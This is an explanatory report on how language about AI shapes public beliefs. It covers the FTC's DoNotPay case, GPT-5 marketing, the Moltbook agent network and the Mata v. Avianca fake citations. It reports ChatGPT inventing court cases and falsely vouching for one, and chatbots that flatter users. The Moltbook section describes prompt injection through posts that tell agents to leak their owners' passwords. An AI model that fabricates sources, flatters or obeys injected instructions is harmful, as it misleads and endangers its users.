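Chen and colleagues found that a five-minute video raised people's ratings of what LLMs can think and feel, but Hou's team found that seven or eight pages of prose describing AI in human-like terms had almost no effect. Two differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results.

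Hou's team did not ask readers about the mental capacities of LLMs. A reader could come away thinking that LLMs "understand" and still blame the developer for a bad answer, want a human doctor and think AI is good for society on balance. The Princeton team also changed the message, whereas Hou's editors tried to change only the wording of each sentence and keep its meaning.

| | Ratings of mental capacities | Opinions about AI in society |
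|---|---|---|
| New message | Rose after the companion video | Shifted on social impact and testing after the warnings |
| New words, same message | Not tested | Little or no change |

The results fit the idea that an article's message influences readers but its wording mostly doesn't. Human-like verbs might still affect beliefs about a chatbot's mind without affecting opinions about policy, a possibility that hasn't been tested. Hou's team has published its packets in full, so someone could give them to new readers and ask the Princeton questions about remembering, intending and feeling. If human-like wording raised those ratings, the critics would be right about its effect on what readers believe, though not about the consequences for blame. Any rise would probably be small, since even the Princeton machine video didn't change such ratings.

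### Years of exposure

Participants in Hou's study had heard AI described in human terms long before the experiment, and 89% of them had used a chatbot. If those descriptions had already influenced them, a few pages in either human-like or plain wording would change their beliefs little. The experiment measures the effect of brief added exposure, so it can't show what participants would believe if journalists had always written about "text generators" that "output" answers.

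Hou's team acknowledges that repeated exposure might have an effect that one session doesn't, and that even a small effect could matter across a very large readership. But a small shift could just as well disappear by the next day. The team did not survey participants again, so the study can't show whether a small shift would last.

A long-term study would also have to decide which language to follow. If Zhou's findings hold beyond health, people see relatively little of the most human-like language in newspapers. They may see much more of it when they use chatbots, which answer in the first person and often in a friendly tone. The Augsburg participants felt closer to Kai after one short conversation, and regular users have conversations like that every day. A study that followed only what people read about chatbots would miss those conversations.

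## DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" and the language of marketing

Hou's team changed the verbs in the articles but kept the claims the same. Advertisers also choose the claims, and buyers often read them before trying the product. DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer", had to answer for its claims to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. The case left a detailed record of what the advertisements promised and what the product did.

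### What DoNotPay sold

Joshua Browder founded DoNotPay in 2015 to help people fight traffic tickets, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It grew into a subscription service that cost $36 every two months. Subscribers could use it for chores such as claiming rebates and for legal matters such as divorce settlements, restraining orders and small claims lawsuits.

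The advertisements reproduced in the FTC's *Complaint* called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could sue anyone at the press of a button. One page warned people against "iffy demand letter templates" and promised an "ironclad" letter instead. The website also displayed a quotation attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that compared the robot lawyer's work to a human lawyer's. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper lets young people publish their writing.

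The product was much simpler. An assault victim who chose "Sue Now" had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but it answered anything the victim typed with the same message about updating profile settings. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be costly. The letter seems no better than an unreliable template. DoNotPay also promised that another tool could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, given only the owner's email address.

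The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021 for practising law without a licence. Two months later the chief executive promised to stop using the "world's first robot lawyer" slogan. In June 2023 the company told the Bar it had removed "robot lawyer" from its website and social media, but the FTC found the slogan on TikTok that August and in Apple's App Store in November.

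### The charges and the settlement

In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint alleging that DoNotPay had advertised its AI as working like a human lawyer without testing whether it did. The company had not employed or retained lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features, and its employees had not tested the documents that most of those features produced. The service was connected to ChatGPT, but the FTC alleged that the company used no technology trained on a comprehensive, up-to-date body of American law.

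DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court ruled on the FTC's account. A spokesperson told Ars Technica that the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago", out of millions, and services the company had long since discontinued.

The five commissioners approved the final order unanimously in January 2025. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, about the price of a year's subscription for 890 people. The company also had to email customers who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years and bars DoNotPay from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional.

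The case is better evidence about the advertisements than about what people believed. Some subscribers complained that the documents were unfit for use, and a man who sued DoNotPay in a separate case said some of his were "poorly or inaccurately drafted". These customers had evidently expected usable documents. But nobody surveyed the customers who didn't complain, and some of them may have taken "robot lawyer" as a joke. The FTC did not need to know what customers believed, because US law treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase.

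### Evidence has to come before the claim

One of the FTC's two charges was that DoNotPay's claims about its AI were false or misleading, or that the company had no evidence for them when it made them. Under this rule, a company that advertised its chatbot as drafting contracts as well as a lawyer, without ever checking, would be in violation even if the claim were true. The FTC therefore did not have to measure how much worse DoNotPay's letters were than a lawyer's.

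The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines the evidence DoNotPay now needs. The evidence must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field, and qualified people must gather it objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate and reliable. To test its robot lawyer, the company could give the same hundred disputes to the chatbot and to practising lawyers, then ask other lawyers to grade the resulting letters without knowing who wrote them. The order covers medicine, accounting, translation, teaching and scientific research as well as law. It binds only DoNotPay, but the law against deceptive advertising also applies to other companies.

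A strict standard could discourage cheap alternatives to lawyers, and without them many people with a small dispute would have no help. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, and commissioner Melissa Holyoak responded in a joint statement that the settlement did not mean consumers should use expensive professionals. A company can still advertise a cheap tool that drafts a letter, but it needs evidence if it says the letter is as good as a lawyer's.

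### "A legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything"

Large AI companies also compare their products with professionals. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, likened GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything" (Smith, 2025). OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands".

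OpenAI offered far more evidence than DoNotPay had. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students, 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. A more powerful version, GPT-5 pro, scored 88.4% on graduate-level science questions. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 had also outperformed OpenAI's other models on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law and engineering.

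These results support the claim that GPT-5 was better than its predecessors and very good at some kinds of expert problem, but they don't support a claim of expertise in "anything". The percentages alone also don't show how a doctor or an engineer would have scored on the same test. Under the standard in the DoNotPay order, OpenAI would have had to compare GPT-5 with professionals in each field it claimed, or claim less. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on research-level mathematics a year later would not count, because the evidence has to exist when the company makes the claim.

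Altman could argue that he was describing an impression, since he told journalists before the launch that GPT-5 "really feels like" talking to such an expert. US law is more lenient towards vague boasts than towards factual claims. But a doctorate is a specific qualification, and a listener may reasonably take the comparison as a promise about how far to trust the answers. Someone who believes it may feel less need to check them, even though chatbots have invented citations that lawyers then included in court filings.

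The Star's *OpenAI's GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day* (2025) reports that some users complained within a day that the model still made up information and got simple maths and spelling wrong. The developer Simon Willison, who had early access, called it "competent" and his new favourite model. Launch-day complaints are a poor measure of how often a model fails, but "competent" might have sounded better to users who had not been expecting PhD-level ability.

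### What the label "AI" does

The word "AI" can change how people see a product. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 people about a system, giving each person one of ten names for it. People saw a system called "artificial intelligence" as more competent than one called an "algorithm", about as competent as one called a "computer program", and more human-like than a system with most of the other names. The name made no significant difference to whether people thought the system would beat a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or making a medical diagnosis.

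In a second experiment with 622 people, most read about a system that assigned or evaluated someone's work, and the rest read about a human manager. People trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm" than when it was called an "artificial intelligence". The label "AI" can therefore make a system sound both more impressive and less trustworthy. These studies predate ChatGPT, and none of the participants used a system.

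In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse that was described to them in three ways. For two of these, the researchers falsely claimed that AI was helping, either by predicting the cursor's path or by reading signals from the student's body. The students expected to do much better with the supposed AI, rating their chances at about 5.6 out of 7, against 3.6 with the plain mouse. Their speed, error rates and ratings of effort hardly changed, but in interviews they described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster, and nobody suspected a trick. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the result may not carry over to chatbots, because people may judge a chatbot's answers more subjectively than a mouse.

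### Big promises attract users and can disappoint them

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested descriptions of a trip-planning chatbot. They told participants that it was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. Customer-service workers actually typed all the replies, without knowing which description the participant had read.

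| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in trying it, among people who had not used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to continue using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

*The first row comes from a separate group of 80 people.*

Khadpe and colleagues found that an impressive description nearly doubled people's interest in trying a chatbot but made those who had used it less willing to continue. They attribute this to people judging a product against what they expected. This is a problem for marketers, who usually get credit for the initial interest.

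The evidence for modest descriptions is weaker than the table suggests. In a follow-up with five descriptions, the toddler description scored 4.42 for willingness to continue, while the young student, recent graduate and trained professional scored between 3.35 and 3.55, with no significant differences among them. Most of the benefit seems to come from promising very little. The replies also came from competent humans who could find flights, so they were bound to exceed what people expected of a toddler. A bad chatbot with the same description might only have met those expectations.

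Six years later, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used real LLMs in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They showed each of 162 people a product page for one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic, describing it either accurately or as a better or worse model. Participants then used the model to make an image, write a message to a potential employer and invent funny acronyms.

Before using the model, people who had seen an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who had seen a deflated one. After use, the first group's ratings fell and the second group's rose, but the gap did not close completely. This only partly agrees with Khadpe's result, because overselling led to disappointment but did not leave oversold users with the lower opinion. The difference may be in the descriptions, since calling a model GPT-3.5 is much less disparaging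 than calling it a toddler.

The quality of the finished work depended on the model, and the description had no detectable effect. GPT-5 graded the work and agreed only modestly with human graders, though about as well as they agreed with one another. Descriptions did seem to affect how people worked. On the acronyms, oversold users sent more and shorter messages and submitted answers closer to the model's own wording. But a top model can't be oversold and a bottom one can't be undersold, so two-thirds of the oversold users had the weakest models and two-thirds of the undersold users had the strongest. Some of the short, repeated requests may have come from people whose chatbot kept giving poor answers.

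Morabito and colleagues controlled for the model's strength when they analysed how ratings changed, so that result is more reliable. But their experiment, like Khadpe's, covered a single session, so neither can show what a subscriber thinks of a chatbot after three months.

Correcting an inflated belief may be harder than creating one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that flattered them, some with a label disclosing the flattery. The label lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on how much the advice swayed people. Correcting beliefs through the emails DoNotPay had to send was even harder, since some went to people who had subscribed four years earlier.

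Shoppers may not punish false AI claims either. In *AI-washing* (2025), participants learned whether a company claimed to use AI and whether it really did. They thought much less of a company that denied using AI but used it anyway. But they were about as willing to buy from a company that falsely claimed to use AI as from one that truthfully said it did. If real customers react similarly, they will do little to deter false claims, and regulators will have to do more.

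### The FTC's course in 2026

The FTC has continued to pursue companies that make false claims about AI products. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an "AI-powered" marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). At the end of September, Bolt (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating leading AI companies over accountability and consumer safety. That inquiry might not lead to any case about advertising.

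The agency has also proposed a different use of the law on deception. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a draft policy statement, released in July, that is a warning to companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the legal risk arises when developers make such changes without clearly disclosing them.

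Critics think the FTC is overreaching. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) likens the proposal to the agency's 1978 plan to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The *Washington Post* mocked that plan for turning the agency into a "great national nanny", and Congress then curbed its powers. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and urge the FTC to concentrate on protecting consumers.

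The proposal would also be harder to enforce than the rule on evidence. In the DoNotPay case, the FTC could compare a specific promise with the company's evidence for it. Under the proposal, the FTC might have to decide which of a chatbot's possible answers was accurate before it could say that a developer had distorted the answer.

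## Moltbook and the reports of plotting bots

The FTC could hold DoNotPay to its promises because the company had made them itself. The most startling claims about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came instead from anonymous posts, people with products to sell, famous technologists and headline writers, mostly within a week or two in early 2026.

An AI agent is a program that uses an LLM to converse and to carry out tasks, such as sorting email or booking travel. Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software that is installed on the agent owner's computer and can access the owner's files and messaging apps. Owners usually gave their agent a simple personality and then told it to join Moltbook.

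### Ten days in early 2026

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on Wednesday 28 January. It looked like the forum site Reddit, but only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. That evening an account posted an essay on error correction that *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) identifies as the start of the site's talk about machine consciousness. On Thursday another account started a religion called Crustafarianism by announcing that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 prophet seats left. The first posts hostile to humans appeared early on Friday.

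That Friday, Moltbook's account on X reported 2,129 agents. By Monday 2 February, the site claimed more than 1.5 million. By then, screenshots had spread far beyond the site, including one of a post that proposed a language only agents could understand. An agent named "evil" had posted that the age of humans was a nightmare about to end. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared it to science fiction. We Got This Covered's *AI agents just launched their own social media platform* said the *Terminator* films "seem quite real now".

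While excitement about Moltbook was still growing, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risks, checked the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to people who were marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

The site went offline at the weekend because its database was open to anyone on the internet. On Monday the security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that outsiders could have read and changed everything in it, including 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Gal Nagli, who did the work, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the site was still counting those, they made up most of its claimed population.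 Li collected posts and a sample of comments up to 10 February and found 55,932 accounts that had written something.

### What the headlines led readers to believe

*'We Are the New Gods'* (Small, 2026), an article in Entrepreneur, states as fact in its headline that the bots are "Plotting Against Humans". Anyone who read only the headline would think the agents were working towards a common goal. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune ran on 6 February, has a similar headline, in which agents "plot to overthrow humans". As with LaMDA, the story is less alarming than its headline. It explains that some people seem to be posing as bots, and one of its subheadings is "Skynet is not here, experts say".

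The headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* mentions both a threatened "total purge" of humanity and a "hoax." This leaves readers to choose between a real threat and a fake one, and omits the possibility that real agents wrote much of the material without any plan behind it.

The headline of Brown (2026), *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, is accurate about the plot, though a reader could conclude from it that there was nothing to worry about. Even the calmest of the group, NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026), called the platform "just for AI bots", which repeats the site's own description of who was posting as fact.

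The hostile posts were also rare, making up 0.43% of posts before the shutdown and 0.06% afterwards by Li's count. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered nine days of activity and found that pro-human sentiment outnumbered anti-human sentiment by 21 to 1. Articles about agents doing routine tasks, such as helping their owners with spreadsheets, would have been more representative, but few people would have shared them.

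### How much of it did people write?

Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent checks the site on a schedule, which its developers call a heartbeat. Agents that run without human prompting should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent at irregular times will make the intervals uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1.

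Only 9,838 accounts had posted often enough for Li to classify them. Li counts the 15.3% of these that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes.

| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
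| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but the table supports this less strongly, since three themes began with irregular accounts and Li could not classify the originators of two others. Owners had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown, so Li treats a theme's decline as a sign that it depended on people. But "my human", which Li says came from the site's own instructions, declined more than talk of consciousness did, so a decline doesn't show whether people were behind a theme.

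Li also uses the shutdown as the main check on the timing method, but describes it inconsistently. Li reports in one place that human-run accounts came back first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed before people did. Li also describes a 44-hour gap, but the start and end times given are almost 68 hours apart.

A more basic problem is that agents can post irregularly without human help. Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection* that an agent may wake early because another account mentioned it, or stop because its owner closed a laptop. The first consciousness post may have come from such an agent. Li's description of it matches a post that Lewis attributes to an account called Dominus. That same night, Dominus submitted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could type it. Li took the post's sophisticated discussion of quantum computing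 and neuroscience as a hint of human authorship, but LLMs write such essays easily.

Posting at machine speed shows that software submitted the text, but a person could still have chosen the subject. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Lai, Woemmel and colleagues interviewed 11 agent owners and surveyed 53. About 94% of those surveyed had changed their agent's set-up. One owner had talked to his agent at length about books that had influenced him, then watched for an original thought. Another didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned approval points and nobody flagged it as spam. The survey covered owners of unusually distinctive agents, who may be more involved than most. Their answers suggest that software wrote much of Moltbook under some human influence, but no study has established what share of the viral posts people led.

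### What the agents did, and what people inferred

Agents can post and reply without a person prompting each message. Once an owner has installed Moltbook's instructions, the agent fetches a checklist from the site at set intervals, then reads the feed and may comment or post. Li gives the interval as at least four hours, while *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 30 minutes. Ethan Mollick, who researches AI at the Wharton School, told NPR that there were "genuinely a lot of agents there" connecting autonomously.

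Ideas also spread between accounts. Lewis traces one to AI-Noon, an assistant in a Muslim household in Singapore, which described *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to verify a saying of the Prophet. A security agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to checking whether software and memory files could be trusted. It had posted pairs of comments, each hundreds of characters long, within thousandths of a second of each other, too fast for anyone to have been typing them. Other accounts then used the term *isnad* in more than 4,600 posts and comments, over two-thirds of which mentioned neither agent.

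To plot together, agents would need to reply to one another, and on Moltbook they seldom did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of those who wrote posts never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Agents obeyed hard limits and the steps in their checklist, but ignored gentler advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site added it to the checklist. This behavior fits programs following instructions better than a movement with its own goals.

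The agents' posts about feelings are no better evidence that they have feelings than LaMDA's replies to Lemoine were, because the set-up encouraged such posts. Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about "AI/agent life". In April, Lewis found that OpenClaw's standard personality file opened with a statement that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". LLMs have also learned from Reddit threads and science fiction, so Mollick was not surprised that the posts combined the two. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents that talked most about consciousness interacted least, which would be odd if they were founding a new society.

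### Why the story caused both alarm and sympathy

The Moltbook stories combined two claims, that the bots acted independently and that they had feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, had already separated these claims in four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information. To suggest autonomy, the researchers wrote that Corion had turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and had decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. To suggest sentience, they wrote that it had felt intense pleasure in the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could neither act on its own nor feel anything.

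The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. Each description raised the belief that AI may be harmful by about half a point on a 7-point scale. In the last two experiments, all 2,192 participants were told about both qualities. In both experiments, autonomy increased the sense of threat but sentience did not.

The second experiment offers a likely explanation. People who read only that Corion had feelings rated it 37 points out of 100 more autonomous than the comparison group did. They seem to have assumed that a machine that feels can also act for itself, and the researchers suggest that this assumption caused the alarm. The alarm disappeared when the text ruled the assumption out. The effect also occurred in reverse, though less strongly. People who read only about autonomy rated Corion about 30 points more sentient.

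Sentience had the larger effect on how much of a mind people saw in Corion. In the two combined experiments, it also had a larger effect on moral concern, such as agreement that AIs deserve respect, although the two effects were close in the last one.

These results suggest how readers could both fear the Moltbook bots and feel sorry for them. An agent that proposes a secret language sounds independent, so readers assume it also has an inner life. An agent that laments losing its memory sounds as if it has feelings, so readers assume it also has a will of its own. Fear and sympathy can coexist because fear concerns what the machine might do to us and sympathy concerns what we might do to it, but they don't reinforce each other much. People who read that Corion was both autonomous and sentient saw the most mind in it, but they showed no more moral concern than those who read only that it was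 sentient. In the largest experiment, they also felt no more threatened than the other groups.

The effects on perceived threat were small. In the last experiment, autonomy accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. It did not change support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested this. Corion was fictional, and the researchers described its abilities as facts, without quoting a sceptical expert.

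Nobody appears to have polled the public on Moltbook, so its effect on beliefs is unknown. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 March, found that a larger share of Americans than before expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But worries about jobs and data centres were also growing, and the poll can't show whether Moltbook contributed. The Sentience Institute's figures on belief in sentient AI stayed flat, but neither survey would pick up a scare that lasted a fortnight in February.

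### From alarm to dismissal

Once it was clear that people could post as bots, some commentators concluded that the whole site was staged. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, recommends an *MIT Technology Review* article that called the site "more puppetry than autonomy". The article quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that develops agents for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". A person does have to set up an agent, but the claim is misleading because the agent then posts on a schedule without anyone approving each message. Lewis complains that news outlets used Li's study to show that many of the manifestos were fake, but ignored its finding that tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another.

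Brown's column shows how a debunking can obscure a real danger. It reports that anyone could have found the agents' access keys, but only as evidence that people might have written the alarming posts. Its discussion of the risk that agents could prompt one another to use the tools connected to them ends with a post from X pointing out that they "only have tools we give them". But those tools were the problem, because, as Live Science explained, people who wanted OpenClaw as an assistant had to give it access to messaging apps, phone numbers and bank accounts.

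Moltbook was a security risk whether or not its bots were plotting anything. An agent reads posts written by strangers, and a post can contain hidden instructions, such as to send the owner's passwords to an attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The open database that let people pose as bots made this risk worse, because it also let outsiders edit any post that thousands of agents were about to read. Vicsek and Pinter suspected that people might dismiss a real problem because it sounds like the plot of a film. Moltbook may be a good example, though nobody has measured how many readers reacted that way.

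Many people recognised the practical risks. The day after Wiz published its findings, Fortune (2026) reported security researchers' view that the spectacle was a distraction from exposed passwords and widespread malware. Karpathy, by then calling the site a "dumpster fire", warned people not to run such software on their own computers. Stewart, who had exposed the fake screenshots, told the Associated Press that agents able to perform tasks autonomously were "not science fiction". The database was closed within days, but in posts collected up to 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues still found access keys and login tokens that agents had published themselves.

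## The poll in which 45% said ChatGPT looks up its answers

How far people should believe a chatbot's answer depends partly on how the chatbot produces it. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Some 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the most accurate description, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each reply.

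The institute's report was mainly about regulation, which most respondents supported, and drew no larger conclusion from this question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), a reanalysis of the public data by an education researcher at Arizona State University, gives the question more attention.

| Question | Chose the accurate answer | Most popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | 86% | Play video games or control robots (5% each) |
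| How did they learn to write? | 39% | Programmers wrote down the rules (33%) |
| What happens when you ask one a question? | 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What is an AI "hallucination"? | 51% | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

Regular users did no better on the third question, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. Using a chatbot gives few clues about how it produces answers, because retrieved and generated answers look the same on the screen.

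Some respondents must have guessed, but few can have guessed blindly. Blind guesses would spread evenly over the four options, and only 6% chose the hidden human writer, so blind guessing can account for at most about six points of any option's share. More people probably picked whatever sounded most like a computer, especially among the 42% who had never used a chatbot. The word "guesses" may also have put off users whose chatbot is usually right.

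The last question tested whether people knew the term "hallucination", so Mishra goes too far in concluding from it that half the public doesn't know chatbots make things up. Someone who has caught ChatGPT inventing a restaurant may never have heard the word.

### What a database would guarantee

People are used to the ways a database fails. If it has no record, the search comes back empty. If a record is wrong, somebody entered it wrongly, and it can be corrected. Precise details such as a docket number, a date and the names of three judges are therefore a good sign, because they suggest that a clerk once wrote them down.

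An LLM's developers adjust billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and whatever it has learned about court cases is spread through those numbers rather than stored in a list. It will often describe a famous case correctly, because the case appears many times in the training text. When a user asks for an obscure one, it may make up a name, a court and a page number in the right format, because it has learned the format too. An invented citation can look just as specific as a real one, and the user doesn't get an empty result unless the model has learned to answer "I don't know."

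Mishra thinks that believing chatbots look up answers in a database leads people to trust them more than they should, and that this belief may underlie many problems with AI misinformation. The mechanism is plausible, but it is harder to establish that it explains much of what people do. The best-known example involves a lawyer.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years of experience, all in state courts, needed federal cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, but his firm's research service gave him little access to them. According to the judge's opinion, *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a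 super search engine".

He first told ChatGPT to argue that the deadline was paused, and it produced a general argument with no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and it supplied them, including at least six decisions that did not exist.

Schwartz tried to look up one of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He testified that he had thought ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere", and that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. That would have been sensible if ChatGPT were a search engine, but with an LLM it led him to dismiss the best evidence he had that the case was invented. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. ChatGPT was generating another likely reply, not checking records.

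Two of the cases ChatGPT gave him did turn up in his firm's research service, which may have reassured him. He could have found problems in the others by reading them closely. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and becomes a different man's claim over a flight he missed because of overbooking. Another decision cites itself as a precedent.

Judge Castel did not accept all of Schwartz's account. Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March 2023 that they couldn't find the cases, and the court ordered copies in April, but Schwartz and his colleague admitted nothing until 25 May. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and consciously avoided the truth. Schwartz also faced punishment, which gave him a reason to describe an innocent mistake, so his testimony is imperfect evidence of what he believed. Still, the belief is a good explanation of the first filing, because few lawyers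 would knowingly cite fake cases that the other side could look up in minutes.

More recently, LAist reports, a lawyer for the insurer State Farm cited seven non-existent cases across eight filings. She wrote that she had thought her AI tool, Irys, was linked to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. She was wrong about Irys, though other products do work that way.

### Counting the invented citations

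Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His list had 116 in May 2025 and 712 by the end of that year. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The list had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

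Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about. According to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

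New cases are now appearing more slowly. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. He has probably found many older cases late, because the 2026 figures and the 712 cases known at the end of 2025 add up to 2,102, about 230 short of the current total. He will presumably find more from the recent quarters too, so some of the drop may disappear. But the latest figure is so much lower that late finds are unlikely to account for the whole drop, which came while lawyers were using AI more.

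The mistakes that remain are harder to catch. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions courts had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. AI can also cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support. A lawyer who learned from *Mata* only to check that every case exists would miss all of these errors.

### When a chatbot does look things up

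In 2023 it was wrong to say that ChatGPT looked up its answers. By the time of the Searchlight poll it was partly right, because chatbots could search the web before answering. When they do, the software sends a search query and adds text from the pages it finds to the conversation. The LLM then writes an answer from that text, still one word after another. One of Yazan and colleagues' quiz questions happened to show why this is useful. It asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname while the experiment ran, but by 29 November it was Guyana. A model relying only on its training would have kept giving Suriname as its answer.

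Search engines, meanwhile, have added AI answers. In the same month as the Searchlight poll, the Pew Research Center found that 65% of 5,153 US adults at least sometimes saw AI summaries in their search results. In a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked people who had used Google's Gemini in the past week how they had reached it, and 47% had seen an AI answer at the top of a Google search. Someone who has only seen AI in search results has good reason to say that it looks things up.

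However, the poll's phrases "the exact answer" and "a database" are still misleading, because the web isn't a checked collection of facts and the LLM composes its answer from what it finds. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes an example from February 2025, when Google's AI summaries drew on an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

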